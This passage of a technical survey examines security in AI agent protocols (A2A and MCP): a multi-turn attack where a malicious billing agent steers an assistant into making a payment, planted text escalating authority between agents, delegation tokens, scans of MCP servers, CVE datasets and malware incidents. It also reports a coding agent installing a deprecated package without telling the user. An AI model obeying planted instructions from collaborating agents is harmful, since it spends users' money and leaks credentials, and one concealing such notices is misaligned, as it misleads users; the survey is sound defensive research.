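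1. The assistant asks about invoice 2041. The billing agent confirms the error and asks for the order number, as an honest agent would.
2. The billing agent asks how the firm makes its payments, supposedly to prepare the corrected invoice. The assistant describes its `send_payment` tool.
3. The billing agent presents a payment as the last step of the correction: `[PLACEHOLDER: request to use send_payment]`.
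4. The assistant makes the payment, and the billing agent returns a normal-looking corrected invoice.

The employee may see only the final invoice unless the host asks for confirmation of payments. If the assistant does not immediately carry out the third step, the billing agent can respond with a reason or a smaller request, which a planted email cannot do.

HEAL Security's summary of the research lists four conditions that make the attack feasible: the session keeps its history, it allows many turns, the attacker's model can adapt, and users do not see the intermediate messages. A malicious MCP server with a model behind it could attempt the same attack over several calls, because an MCP host keeps the conversation in its model's context even though the protocol has no sessions, and a server can ask questions through `input_required`. The summary therefore overstates the difference between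 MCP and A2A when it says that MCP's largely stateless design limits such attacks, although long exchanges are more routine in A2A.

Unit 42 demonstrated the attack in a proof of concept and reports no vulnerability in A2A. It attributes the attack to the trust that agents place in their collaborators, a problem that would affect any protocol that retains earlier turns.

An attacker can also target someone else's conversation. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for a `contextId`. Another customer of the billing agent could log in normally and start a new task under the firm's `contextId`. The agent might then answer from the firm's history, and the intruder's messages would become part of the record it uses for the firm's next question. The attacker would need the identifier, and is more likely to get it from a leak than by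 guessing, since the specification's examples include long random ones. Lotfi and colleagues propose that servers record an owner for each context and reject everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it.

### Authority that grows along the way

An agent may accept a request from a trusted agent that it would refuse from an unknown one. RBC-Ukraine's *Експерти б'ють на сполох* reports that the security company Pillar Security found an example in the code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. Planted text could make a public bot with few rights write a tag that summons a second, more powerful bot. The repository treated the public bot as a trusted collaborator, so the second bot treated the tag as a developer's request and could read access tokens. Google fixed the flaw but paid no bounty, because a successful attack also needed social engineering and a human maintainer's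 final approval.

In October 2026, iXBT.com reported on similar demonstrations by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7 and others. One agent picks up a planted instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carries it out because it trusts the sender. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting", while Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec regards it as a form of prompt injection. The Rapid7 flaw had a severity score of 2.7 out of 10, and the one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. The Google flaw was a web client that followed redirects to internal addresses, so its score reflects a conventional bug at the end of the chain more than the trust between agents.

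### A payment that passes through three agents

Suppose the supplier corrects the invoice and the employee approves a payment of 1,000 euros. The assistant passes the job to a bookkeeping agent run by the firm's accountants. That agent checks the ledger and then asks the bank's payment agent to make the transfer.

In the simplest set-up, the assistant holds a bearer token for the firm's account and passes it on with the task. The payment agent can verify that the bank's authorization server issued the token, that it has not expired and that it permits payments. The token may also name the employee. But the payment agent can't tell whether the assistant, the bookkeeping agent or a thief is presenting it. An intruder who controls the bookkeeping agent could change the payment from 1,000 euros to 10,000, or keep the token and use it later.

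Lotfi and colleagues recommend OAuth Token Exchange, in which an agent trades the token it received for a new one. The authorization server can narrow the permission at each trade and record who asked for it. After two trades, the token that reaches the payment agent could contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
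  "exp": 1796463000,
  "scope": "payment:send",
  "payment_limit": {
    "invoice": "2041",
    "amount": "1000.00 EUR",
    "payee": "[SUPPLIER ACCOUNT]"
  },
  "act": {
    "sub": "bookkeeping-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "accounts-assistant" }
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "[HASH OF THE BOOKKEEPING AGENT'S PUBLIC KEY]" }
}
```

`iss` is the authorization server that signed the token, `sub` is the person whose authority it carries, `aud` is the only service that should accept it, and `exp` is its expiry time. `act` identifies the agent now acting for the employee, with the previous agent nested inside. `cnf` ties the token to a key, so whoever presents the token must also sign the request with the matching private key. `payment_limit` is an invented field for this example, and the bank would have to define its own.

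| What the payment agent wants to know | Plain bearer token | Token that names each delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and still valid? | Yes | Yes |
| What does it permit? | Any payment from the account | 1,000 euros to one payee for invoice 2041 |
| Which agent is presenting it? | Unknown | The bookkeeping agent, or someone who has its private key |
| Which agent had the task before? | Unknown | The assistant |
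| Did planted text mislead an agent? | Unknown | Unknown |

The narrower token protects against an intruder who changes the amount or account after the authorization server has set the limits. It does not help if the assistant was working from a fraudulent invoice, because the attacker's account number would then be in the token. As with `requestState`, the payment agent must enforce single use itself, or the bookkeeping agent could present the same token twice.

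Permission requests can also travel back up the chain. If the payment agent needs further approval, it sets its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The bookkeeping agent can then set its own task to the same state, and the assistant asks the employee. The employee sees a request that seems to come from the assistant, and nothing in the protocol identifies the agent that started it. Lotfi and colleagues call this "multi-hop identity loss". A dishonest bookkeeping agent could collect a credential meant for the payment agent and reuse it.

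The specification addresses part of this problem by recommending that credentials be sent directly to the agent that needs them, outside A2A. Credentials that must pass along the chain should be usable only by the agent that asked for them. Lotfi and colleagues reply that nobody can follow that advice reliably when the protocol doesn't identify which agent asked, so they want a signed record of the delegation to accompany each request. Their argument is strongest for credentials passed through A2A. Direct delivery keeps the bookkeeping agent from seeing the credential, but the employee still has to work out who will receive it.

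### Formal and comparative studies

Lotfi and colleagues found these flaws by modeling the specification with 37 states and 76 transitions. They assumed that every party, including the attacker, obeys all the rules and uses every optional protection. A language model extracted the rules and proposed attacks, and the researchers reviewed those that a second pass failed to refute. Of the 15 distinct candidates they reviewed, they confirmed 11 and rejected four because existing rules prevented them.

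The confirmed flaws include update streams that continue after a client has lost access, and circular delegation chains in which agents wait for one another forever. The reported F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision and recall, counts only flaws among the method's own candidates. It implies that the method missed none of those, but A2A could have other flaws that the method never proposed.

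The researchers also built separate models of context ownership, skill claims and delegation in the formal languages Alloy and TLA+. In each case, the software found an attack under the current rules and none after the researchers added their proposed fix. They have not yet reproduced the attacks on running systems. They reported the context and delegation flaws to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on the specification.

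Lotfi and colleagues describe A2ABreak as the first systematic security analysis of A2A. Earlier TLA+ research on combinations of protocols covered A2A alongside MCP, but A2ABreak examines A2A's own task cycle in more detail.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares MCP and A2A with two other agent protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). It finds that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and defines no threat model, and that neither Agora nor ANP has been rigorously assessed for security or tested under attack. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the comparison relies on published literature and does not analyse the specifications directly. Having fewer known flaws therefore does not show that Agora and ANP are safer than A2A.

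## Scans of public servers and vulnerability records

Many researchers have tested the security of MCP, unlike that of Agora and ANP. They have probed live MCP servers, scanned the source code of thousands more, and categorized flaws that others reported. Published estimates of the share of MCP servers with a security problem range from about 4% to almost 97%, largely because each team defined "problem" differently.

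### Live servers on the internet

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers. Between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and search engines for internet-connected machines. A program then tried to open an MCP session at each address. Four rounds confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla ran a set of security tests called Corvus on 414 of them.

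Corvus sends a server unusual input and examines the response. To test for server-side request forgery, it calls a tool that fetches web pages and gives it the internal address where a cloud machine's credentials are served. To test for a rug pull, it requests the tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. This test would miss a currency converter that changed its definition a week later.

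| Problem | Servers affected | Share of the 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication weakness (no OAuth) | 380 | 91.8% |
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command injection | 38 | 9.2% |
| Accepts input that breaks the tool's schema | 31 | 7.5% |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 | 7.0% |
| Manipulated resource addresses | 24 | 5.8% |
| Prompt injection through tool output | 22 | 5.3% |
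| Exposed tokens | 18 | 4.3% |
| Supply-chain warning signs | 14 | 3.4% |

These rows count alerts from the software, and Padilla has not yet measured how many are false. Padilla reviewed the high-confidence alerts by hand and filed 68 security advisories, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared.

The 91.8% figure is the share of servers without OAuth, though the paper's discussion describes it as the share with no authentication. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed bearer token. In the round of 21 July, Padilla found that anyone could call tools without a credential on 106 of 464 servers (22.8%). The sample also leans towards open servers, because Corvus tested only those that answered its first messages and so missed payment servers that rejected unknown clients.

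Across the 640 servers, Padilla also found 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no login. An attacker who can call such a tool can run commands without finding a bug. Padilla identified the tools from their definitions and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands, so it is unknown how many would give an attacker control of a valuable machine.

One published case shows the limits of testing from outside. When Corvus gave the internal credentials address to a document-processing server called epwforge, the server took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for the baseline request. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the cloud credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to contact the address, but it would also have been slow if no reply came. Padilla did not retrieve any credentials, for ethical reasons, so the test does not establish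 whether the server could reach them. The tool now fetches only from approved addresses, which is a sound repair in either case.

Many of the servers were probably experiments, since 193 of the 464 that responded on 21 July were gone three days later. Only nine of the 41 servers rated critical disappeared in that time. All four rounds came before the protocol's July release, which dropped the opening handshake that the scanner used to recognise a server. Anyone repeating the study would need to update that step.

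In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Their reports led to nine CVE numbers. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025) found OAuth in only 8.5% of the servers it studied, close to Padilla's 8.2%, while 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Servers often use such keys to access another service, such as a bank, so Astrix's figures are weak evidence of who may call the server.

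Like the probe for agent cards, Padilla's scan could not reach private networks. It also missed servers that a host starts on an employee's computer, which Padilla notes may be the majority. Private servers could be better maintained than public ones, or they could be worse because no outsider ever tests them. A firm can get some indication of how secure its own payment server is by running Corvus, which is free, against a test copy.

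### Where listed servers run

OX Security studied where MCP servers run, and its researcher Moshe Siman Tov Bustan presented the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The 15,465 servers the company took from five MCP registries shared 5,095 hostnames. Of those, 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Another 0.45%, or about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet.

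About 117 hostnames (2.3%) no longer led to a server. Six of them belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. These six are the most serious finding because a buyer would take the old server's place and might also receive its users' bearer tokens.

The other figures describe exposure more than weakness. A French firm may want a server outside the United States, but a server in an approved country can still have a command injection flaw. OX Security did not test the servers' software in this survey, so the total of 15,465 is not a count of vulnerable servers. The percentages are shares of hostnames, so a platform that hosts a thousand servers under one name counts once.

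An earlier experiment by OX Security more directly supports the survey's complaint about the lack of vetting. The company submitted a malicious server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Bustan points out that review at listing also has limits, because the operator of a remote server can run code that differs from the code in its public repository. OX Security sells products that address software supply-chain risks, and the article advertises the company's full report and a webinar.

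### What scanners find in source code

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara et al., 2026) ran code analysers on 222 Python servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. The analysers reported 15,962 findings, with at least one weakness in 191 of the servers (86.0%). Missing authorization checks made up 30.4% of the findings, exposure of sensitive information 15.9% and missing authentication 15.3%.

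The paper gives no false-positive rate for these findings. A missing login, for example, may not be a flaw if only the user's own host can start the server. A language model drafted many of the search rules, and the researchers refined them until they ran without errors, which is a weaker test than checking them against known flaws.

Kumar and colleagues placed 65.9% of the 191 servers in their "High" and "Very High" risk bands. They first gave each server a score R, based on how severe and how numerous its findings were, and then put the scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

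R_norm = 100 × (ln R − ln R_min) / (ln R_max − ln R_min)

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest scores in the sample, so "High" means high compared with the other servers in the study. The riskiest server always gets 100, however safe it is. If every developer fixed enough flaws to halve their server's score, all the logarithms would fall by the same amount and no server would change band.

*Hunt Them All*, by the Trend Micro researchers Oliveira and Fiser, provides the best evidence on false positives. They had an AI agent search more than 19,000 open-source MCP repositories, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass by the same model left just over 15,000. Oliveira and Fiser gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent built on a different model, which kept 438. They read those 438 themselves and confirmed 93.

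In most of the false alarms, the agent ignored the purpose of the program. For example, it sometimes warned that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database, although the server already let its users make those changes. (In SQL injection, input meant as data becomes part of a database command.) The agent also reported missing authentication in 17% of the 438 cases, despite an instruction not to.

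Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 repositories, or 4%, contain an exploitable flaw. They applied the confirmation rate, 93 out of 2,287, to 19,000 repositories. But that rate is the share of alerts that were confirmed, so it should be applied to the roughly 15,000 alerts that remained after the second pass. That gives about 610 flaws, in fewer than 610 repositories, since the 93 confirmed flaws came from only 68 repositories. The true number could be higher, because the agents may have discarded or overlooked real flaws.

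Much of the gap between 86% and 4% comes from how the studies count authentication problems. Missing or faulty authentication and authorization make up more than half of Kumar and colleagues' findings, whereas Oliveira and Fiser excluded missing authentication because most MCP servers lack it. Manual review explains much of the remaining difference.

Scanner scores vary just as widely. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners labelled 96.89% of servers risky, a result the study's researchers considered unreliable. Schipper's scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A firm choosing a currency converter should treat either kind of score as a reason to read the code, and a confirmed flaw as much better evidence.

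### Two readings of the vulnerability records

The public CVE catalogue contains fewer false alarms, because somebody has usually investigated each flaw before it gets a number. Entries that concern MCP are still hard to count. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the catalogue for disclosures up to February 2026 and found 119 records. Removing duplicates and withdrawn or reserved entries left 108. In 72 of these, "MCP" meant something else, such as a Linux driver or a type of chip packaging. The team also dropped eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, leaving 24.

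In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched the US National Vulnerability Database in the same month. The search returned 116 records, of which they kept 35. They found 18 more flaws in the public issue lists of 100 popular servers, for a total of 53.

Shi and colleagues counted only flaws in open-source servers as MCP vulnerabilities, while He and colleagues also counted flaws in clients, development kits and products that build on MCP. For example, only He and colleagues' definition covers their entry on Dive, a desktop host that let a crafted link install an attacker's server without enough confirmation from the user.

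Scope cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the team with the narrower rule kept more records. Only 11 of He and colleagues' 24 entries concern servers. Even if all 12 records they dropped in the last two steps were server flaws, the total would be 23, still 12 short of the other team's 35. Unless the teams labelled the same products differently, He and colleagues either missed at least 12 server flaws in their search or rejected them as unrelated to the protocol.

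The teams agree much better about what goes wrong:

| Type of flaw | He and colleagues (24) | Shi and colleagues (53) |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | 27 |
| Remote code execution or code injection | 4 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 9 |
| Unauthorized access | 2 | 6 |
| DNS rebinding | 2 | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | 0 | 3 |
| SQL injection | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |

In command injection, a value that should be data becomes part of a command the server runs. In path traversal, a file path leads outside the folder the server is supposed to stay in. Remote code execution means that an attacker runs code on someone else's machine, and command injection is one way to do this. The labels "command injection" and "remote code execution" therefore overlap, so the first two rows are best read together. Combined, they make up 46% of one dataset and 55% of the other.

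Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, had flaws of both kinds. Until December 2025, it passed some tool arguments straight to Git's command line. An attacker could supply an option such as `[PLACEHOLDER: a Git option]` in place of a version name, and Git would apply it (CVE-2025-68144). A related flaw let a caller reach repositories outside the permitted one (CVE-2025-68145).

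These are old mistakes, but in MCP a language model often writes the arguments. An attacker who never connects to the server can therefore supply a dangerous value through indirect prompt injection. Shi and colleagues found that 40 of the 53 flaws they studied take effect during a tool call. A server that checks its arguments properly is protected even when an injection has changed what the model sends.

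He and colleagues rate 21 of their 24 entries critical or high. That proportion is weak evidence of how severe MCP flaws are in general, because people are more likely to report serious ones. In Shi and colleagues' dataset, developers took an average of 37.3 days after disclosure to fix a flaw, and the unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable.

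CVE-2026-77244 was added to the catalogue in September 2026, after both searches. The security service Pentest-Tools.com describes it on its *mcp-atlassian* page as an "unauthenticated global credential fallback". The name suggests a confused deputy problem, in which the server uses its stored credential for callers who have none.

### CVE-2025-49596: a web page that could start programs

CVE-2025-49596 is a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, the official tool that developers use to test servers. Inspector has a page that opens in the developer's browser and a proxy that runs on the same computer. The proxy starts the server under test and passes messages between it and the page. According to the CVE entry, versions before 0.14.1 did not authenticate requests to the proxy, which made this attack possible:

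1. A developer starts Inspector, and its proxy waits for requests on the developer's computer.
2. The developer opens an attacker's web page in the same browser.
3. A script on that page sends the proxy a request to start a local server, with `[PLACEHOLDER: attacker's command]` in place of the server's usual start command.
4. The proxy runs the command with the developer's privileges.

The attack works without a language model or a malicious MCP server. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's replies, but the attacker only has to send the request. Having the proxy listen only on the local machine gives little protection, because the browser runs on that machine too. Version 0.14.1 made the proxy require a secret session token and check which site a request came from.

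As in the dispute over local servers, the proxy had to start programs to do its job, so the fix kept that ability but changed who could use it. DNS rebinding attacks reach local servers in a similar way. After the page loads, the attacker's web address switches to point to the victim's own computer, so the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site. He et al. list such a flaw, CVE-2025-66414, in MCP's TypeScript development kit.

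Inspector's flaw is well known, but both datasets omit it. Shi and colleagues' rule excludes it because Inspector is not a server. He and colleagues mention it in their review of earlier research, and their rule appears to cover it, yet it is missing from their 24 entries. This omission contradicts their claim that their filter kept every high-severity MCP case known from public advisories. A firm that used either list to check its developers' computers would miss an outdated copy of Inspector.

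### A fixed version with changing parts

Vulnerability records refer to particular versions of a program, so they help only if a firm knows which code it runs. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reported an example from a lab at Corelight, a network security company. James Lagermann found that over five weeks, a server set to one exact release had run with 15 different sets of dependencies (the outside packages it relies on), although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 had moved to different versions, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

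The cause was how the assistant started the server. It used uvx, which downloads a Python package and runs it. The configuration fixed the version of the server but not the versions of its dependencies. The project supplied a lock file listing an exact version and hash for every package, but uvx ignored it. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it could fetch newer packages from the public registry. An attacker who took over one of those packages, even for a few hours, could get code onto the machine without changing the server's own project. That code would have had wide access, because the servers on this workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

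Corelight then looked at 35 servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them could fetch new dependencies in this way, either at every launch or at every installation or build. The 35 came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own laboratory, so the proportion can't be generalized to all MCP servers. Lagermann also says that every administrator he has spoken to used at least one affected server, but he met them through his work.

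There is better evidence for the remedy, which is to install servers once from lock files with hashes and launch them directly. Corelight did this with five servers, and none of their package lists changed over two weeks and 457 launches. However, frozen code misses security updates. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day. A firm that freezes its payment server therefore needs someone to check the packages for new flaws and update the lock file.

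### Abandoned servers that coding agents remember

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, also from November, describes how servers that their maintainers no longer update still reach developers' computers. If a developer asks a coding agent to set up a server for GitHub without naming a package, the agent picks one that appeared in its training data. This may be an old example server from Anthropic that its maintainers archived in May 2025. GitHub now has its own server, but the agent may not look for it.

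Researchers at Glow Labs read transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the name appeared to come from the model's memory, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package. The researchers left out every session in which the agent chose a maintained server, so the 98% does not measure how often agents choose abandoned ones. They saw the behaviour in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

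Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the archived servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Planted instructions can make the agent start a different program instead of the browser, using the permission the developer gave for browsing. The maintainers replied that they would not fix an archived project. None of the four flaws has a CVE number, so they would not appear in a search of the vulnerability records. Glow Labs had seen no attacks using them.

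The abandoned packages had more than 17.3 million downloads after July 2025 from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, though automated systems may account for many of these. Removing the packages is not simple, because npm lets owners withdraw a package only if it has a single owner, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and no other public package depending on it. The old GitHub server has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in one week.

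Telling the agent to check first may not be enough. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. A program that inspects each command before the agent runs it is a more reliable control, and many coding products already support this. Glow Labs, a security company with a commercial interest in such tools, recommends this approach. A firm could also write a simple version that lists one approved server for each service and blocks the installation of any other.

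## Incidents: what attackers have done

Glow Labs had seen no attacks through the abandoned servers, but attackers have used other MCP servers against real users since at least September 2025. In at least nine published cases up to early December 2026, attackers aimed hostile code or requests at the public, or a flaw exposed real customers' data. The number of victims is often unknown.

### An email server that copied its users' mail

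postmark-mcp is an npm package that lets an assistant send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Its early versions did only that. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that put an extra address in the BCC field of every message. According to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*, the copied mail included password resets, invoices and confidential documents.

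The security company Koi investigated after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use, and CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, carried the warning on 29 September. Techzine says the forwarding went on for months, but BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* dates its start to September, less than a month before the warning. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but that doesn't show how many people used it or how much mail was stolen.

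This was a rug pull in the server's code. The server added the BCC address after the host had sent the call, so an employee who checked the arguments would have seen only the intended recipient. Allowing the server to connect only to Postmark would probably have failed too, because the copies left through the same service as the originals. Existing users would have been safe if they had kept the old version until someone had reviewed the changes in the new one. BeyondMachines recommends such a review for every change, but it also advises people to avoid MCP servers altogether, which this case does not justify.

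### A worm in Python packages

An honest developer's package can turn malicious if an attacker takes over the account that publishes it. The Shai-Hulud worm steals developers' publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of their other packages. Help Net Security reports that in June 2026 a variant hit MCP-themed packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI) and tried to steal keys for AI coding assistants. The report gives no number of victims or stolen keys.

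SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a worm that struck on 3 June. Another outbreak reported that month also involved coding agents, but these similarities aren't enough to treat the two as one.

A lock file with hashes would keep out a hijacked release unless somebody updated the file while that release was available, which may be only minutes or hours. Waiting a few days before accepting any new release would reduce that risk but would also delay security fixes.

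### Fake servers that installed malware

In a report of 26 November 2026, the security company Apiiro described two fake MCP servers on GitHub. They offered to check a trader's points on the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) summarises how they worked:

1. The user finds the server on GitHub, copies it to their computer and adds it to the configuration of a host such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.
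2. The host starts the server, which begins a hidden task before the model calls any tool.
3. On Windows, the task downloads an encrypted program. In Apiiro's test this took about 18 seconds.
4. The program steals stored data and installs a second one, which watches the clipboard and replaces any crypto address the user copies with one of the attackers' own.

The attack did not require a mistake by the model or the host. The server ran with the user's permissions, so asking for approval before each tool call would have come too late.

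The attackers' 23 wallet addresses built into the clipboard program had received about $49,900, at prices on 16 November. Victims may have lost more in other ways. The $49,900 can't all be attributed to the fake servers, because the operation's 36 live GitHub repositories also included fake trading bots, wallet tools and similar programs, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026).

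The attackers also faked the signs of quality a careful developer might look for. Of the 1,319 accounts that starred, copied or commented on the repositories, 1,222 looked like part of a batch created for the purpose. A bot made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by the day of the report, but ThreatRoundup says the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

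Package scanners missed these servers because the attackers never put them in a package registry. A sandbox that blocked the servers' access to the browser's files, the clipboard and unknown network addresses would have prevented most of the harm. ThreatRoundup recommends installing servers only from the vendor's GitHub page or from a registry that verifies publishers.

An MCP server listed in a legitimate registry can still be malicious. In a case from February 2026, the security company Straiker found that attackers had cloned an MCP server for Oura ring health data, promoted it through fake GitHub accounts and got the infected copy into legitimate MCP registries. The copy installed StealC, which steals passwords, crypto wallets and cloud credentials, according to Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware*. Straiker says thousands of developers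 and users were exposed, though not necessarily infected.

The same malware turned up in a much larger campaign called FakeGit. Island, which makes a browser for companies, counted about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as MCP servers or skills. These appeared more than 600 times in public AI catalogues. FakeGit files had over 14 million downloads, but *FakeGit Malware* (Blake, 2026) notes that one person or automated system can generate many downloads.

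Island also describes "AgentBaiting", in which an agent looking for a new capability finds one of the fake repositories. A user who would distrust an unknown GitHub page may be less careful if an assistant suggests it.

Attackers can also exploit a small mistake in a package name. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (June 2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, covers `mcp-server-github`, an npm package whose name resembles that of the old official server for GitHub, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. As soon as someone installed the fake, it sent out details such as the computer's name and the current folder. These could help an attacker choose targets, although a researcher studying name confusion might collect the same details. Blocking packages from running scripts during installation or allowing only those on a fixed list would have stopped this one.

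### Servers that did not check who was calling

In June 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, disclosed that a flaw in its MCP server could have let users at one customer see another customer's data. Asana found the bug itself, took the server offline and fixed it, and said the exposure didn't result from a hack. Customers could have done little to prevent this except not connect to the server. The effective control was for Asana's server to check that each record belonged to the caller's organisation before returning it.

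Attackers did exploit a similar lapse in nginx-ui, a program for managing the nginx web server from a browser. Its MCP feature had two endpoints. `/mcp` required a login and checked the caller's IP address against an approved list, but `/mcp_message` checked only the list, as VulDB's *CVE-2026-33032 in 0xJacky nginx-ui* (2026) explains. The list was empty by default, and the program allowed every address when the list was empty. Anyone who could reach `/mcp_message` could therefore rewrite the web server's configuration and restart it.

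Attackers could take over a server with two web requests, according to the news site Claw Times, which cites Recorded Future's Insikt Group and BleepingComputer for the reports of active attacks. The security company Pluto, which discovered the flaw, found almost 2,700 vulnerable installations online, 235 of them in Germany. The number that attackers took over is unknown.

The fix added the missing login requirement with 27 characters of code. Version 2.3.4 fixed the flaw according to heise's *Patch now! Attackers take control of Nginx servers*, but VulDB lists everything up to 2.3.5 as vulnerable. Version 2.3.6 or later is safe by both accounts. Anyone who kept the default settings would also have been protected if the software had treated an empty list as "allow nobody".

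### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites for web agencies, offered an MCP server through which customers' assistants could manage their hosting. Its managing director, Robert Meyer, published an account of the break-in on 7 November 2026. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, sets out the company's timeline:

| Date | What happened |
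|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server |
| From 23 October | The attacker behaves like an ordinary customer, opens test accounts and tries simple injection attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker opens another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, locks the first account and switches off the MCP server |
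| 5 November | Mittwald blocks affected projects and suspends logins to mStudio, its control panel, and remote access to customer projects |
| 6 November | Mittwald finishes examining 56 compromised projects and finds no others |
| 7 November | Customers regain access to mStudio |

The attacker used the flaw to read session tokens belonging to customers who had used the MCP server. These were bearer tokens for mStudio, so removing sessions from MCP in July would not have made them harmless. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach. Two-factor authentication did not block the attacker, because the customer had already passed that check when mStudio issued the token.

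Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data. It is telling affected customers individually whether the attacker took files, databases or mailboxes, so the full harm is not public. The company advises customers to look for unfamiliar SSH users and keys, which allow remote logins (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mittwald*). Mittwald revoked the stolen tokens, but an intruder who had added an SSH key to a project could return without a token.

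Mittwald had not disclosed the flaw by 13 November. It might be in the company's own code or in one of the open-source MCP libraries. If it is in a library, other companies may have it too. Without knowing the flaw, outsiders cannot tell which control would have kept the attacker out. Narrower tokens, such as the single-project or read-only tokens Cornelißen suggests, would have limited the damage. A short token lifetime would also have helped, although an attacker who could keep reading new tokens from the server could have replaced the expired ones.

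Meyer believes the attacker used AI because the logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer, but an ordinary script can work just as fast. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that Mittwald gave no other evidence of this.

A second attack, on the night before 12 November, used a flaw in Mittwald's website. The company detected no access to internal systems. It restored its other services the next day but left the MCP server offline.

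### What caused the known cases

| Case | Main cause | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Asana, 2025 | Faulty access check | None known |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Malicious code in an update | Called the tool as intended |
| Oura clone, 2026 | Malware in a fake server | None known |
| nginx-ui, 2026 | Missing login check | None |
| FakeGit, 2026 | Malware in fake servers and skills | May have suggested the download |
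| PyPI worm, 2026 | Malware in packages | None known |
| `mcp-server-github`, 2026 | Malicious code that ran at installation | May have chosen the package |
| Mittwald, 2026 | Undisclosed flaw, then stolen tokens | None known |
| Lighter and Aster servers, 2026 | Malware that ran at launch | None |

Six of the nine cases involved malicious software, and two involved faulty access checks. The ninth, Mittwald, combined a flaw of unknown type with stolen credentials. On the published evidence, none needed a model to follow planted instructions. FakeGit comes closest, because a fake repository could fool either an agent or a person, but the malware worked equally well when people found it themselves.

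Stolen credentials play a larger part than the table suggests. Attackers used them to get into Mittwald and tried to obtain them in at least three of the malware cases. A related breach in April 2026 also started with stolen credentials. Adrian's *Hacker fordert von Vercel 2 Millionen USD Lösegeld* describes how an attacker got into the hosting company Vercel through Context.ai, an AI tool that an employee had connected to a Google work account. The attacker misused the tool's OAuth access and demanded $2 million. Adrian doesn't mention MCP, so the case is not among the nine, but a firm that connects an assistant to its mailbox through OAuth takes a similar risk.

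Nine cases are also too few to show that deceived models are rare. If 28% of all incidents involved a deceived model, a random sample of nine would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The real sample is less informative than a random one because the Oura clone and FakeGit spread the same malware and may be the work of one group, and because some kinds of attack are much easier to discover than others.

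### Attacks that leave no trace

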